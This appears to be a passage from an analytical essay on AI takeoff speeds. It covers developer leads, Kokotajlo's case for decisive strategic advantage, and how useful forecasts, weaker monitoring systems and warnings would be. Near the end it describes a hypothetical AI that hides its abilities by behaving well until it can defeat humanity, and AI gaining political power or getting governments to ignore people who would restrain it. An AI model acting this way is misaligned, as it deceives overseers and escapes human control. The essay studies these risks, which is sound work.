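At the pace of training compute, if R is 4, the follower is only 42% of the way up the human range when the leader reaches the top. If R is 10,000, the follower is 91% of the way up. If a contest had a human range as wide as that of chess, and skill rose evenly with each doubling, the leader's system would be about 1,200 rating points ahead in the first case and would score 99.9% against the follower's. In the second case, it would be about 180 points ahead and would score 74%.

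Both developers stay on perfect exponentials, so Barnett is right that large differences in power can arise without a discontinuity. His example is the rifle, which was developed gradually but gave countries that could make it a large advantage over those that couldn't. But the difference is large only if R is small or the lead is long. With R at 10,000, the lead would have to be more than three years to cover 58% of the range.

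### Gradual takeoff and decisive advantage

Kokotajlo (2019) went further in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that even a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, had at least a 30% chance of giving one AI project the ability to take over the world. His evidence came from military history. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast.

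In his scenario, the leading project's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at his stated speeds, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. The lower end of that range is well below the 30 years his argument requires.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a highway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps every project, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

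For example, suppose a rival would need six months to rediscover a project's secret ideas. If public discoveries then make everyone ten times as productive and the project's secrets stay the same, the rival would need only about 18 days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

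The correction applies more to ideas than to chips. Ideas leak, and rivals can rediscover them, but competitors don't gain access to a company's data centers. If the leader's and the follower's compute grow at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind.

A constant lead in time can also become more valuable as a takeoff accelerates. In Gan's 18-month model, suppose two rivals start six months apart and share nothing. The leader is 10% of the way up Gan's index of ability when the follower starts, and the follower is only 29% of the way up when the leader reaches the top. The lead stays at six months and the curve is smooth, but the gap in ability grows from 10% of the index to 71%.

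Kokotajlo still thinks that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as progress speeds up, and that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for such an advantage. That is a guess about concentration, and smooth progress is compatible with either a crowded or a concentrated field. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that high fixed costs could leave only a few leading projects even without a jump, while AI systems that could easily trade improvements would spread ability more widely.

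### Forecasts, weaker systems and warnings

The practical benefits of smooth progress depend on how many generations of models fit into a takeoff. If a developer releases a new generation every six months, the gap between successive generations is the same as a six-month lead, which is 58% of the human range if R is 4 and 9% if R is 10,000. Fewer than two generations therefore fit into the crossing of the human range if R is 4, and more than eleven if R is 10,000.

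If AI takes eleven generations to cross the human range, a forecaster can compare each one with the trend and correct the next prediction. If it takes fewer than two, AI has nearly crossed the range by the time there is an error to correct. Such errors do happen. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. An error of a few months matters little if the crossing takes nearly six years, but it could be half the total if the crossing takes ten months.

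If each new AI is only slightly better than the last, developers can also study failures while they are still small and use trusted older systems to monitor newer ones. Barnett expects failures in such a world to look more like a bad product launch than a sudden conquest. But with R at 4, the older system would be more than half the human range behind the one it monitored.

Faster releases wouldn't solve this. If a takeoff lasts ten months, monthly releases give people ten systems to learn from, but only a month to study each.

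Weaker systems may also hide what they can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ doubles every six months and has reached 200. If it needs an IQ of 800 to defeat humanity, its best plan is to behave well for a year. Its ability would rise smoothly during that year, but its behavior would give no warning. A system might also misjudge its chances and act too early, which would warn people.

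A warning helps only if people can respond before the takeoff is over. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries didn't build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. If a clear warning comes halfway up the human range, a takeoff that crosses the range steadily in ten months leaves five months to respond. Gan's accelerating takeoff takes 18 months, and the same warning leaves three.

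World output may be an especially late warning sign, although Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is based on it. Kokotajlo objects that humanity could lose control of its future before growth visibly speeds up. To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and win over customers and regulators, which can take years. An AI might need less time to gain political power, or to persuade governments to ignore the people who want to restrain it. If new abilities take three years to affect output, an 18-month takeoff would end before its beginning showed up in the statistics.

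Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't clearly depart from its earlier trend until the Industrial Revolution, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The parallel is loose, and Kokotajlo accepts that with AI the faster growth could come first. Christiano made a similar concession when he told Yudkowsky that world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but that this "might be too late to be helpful".
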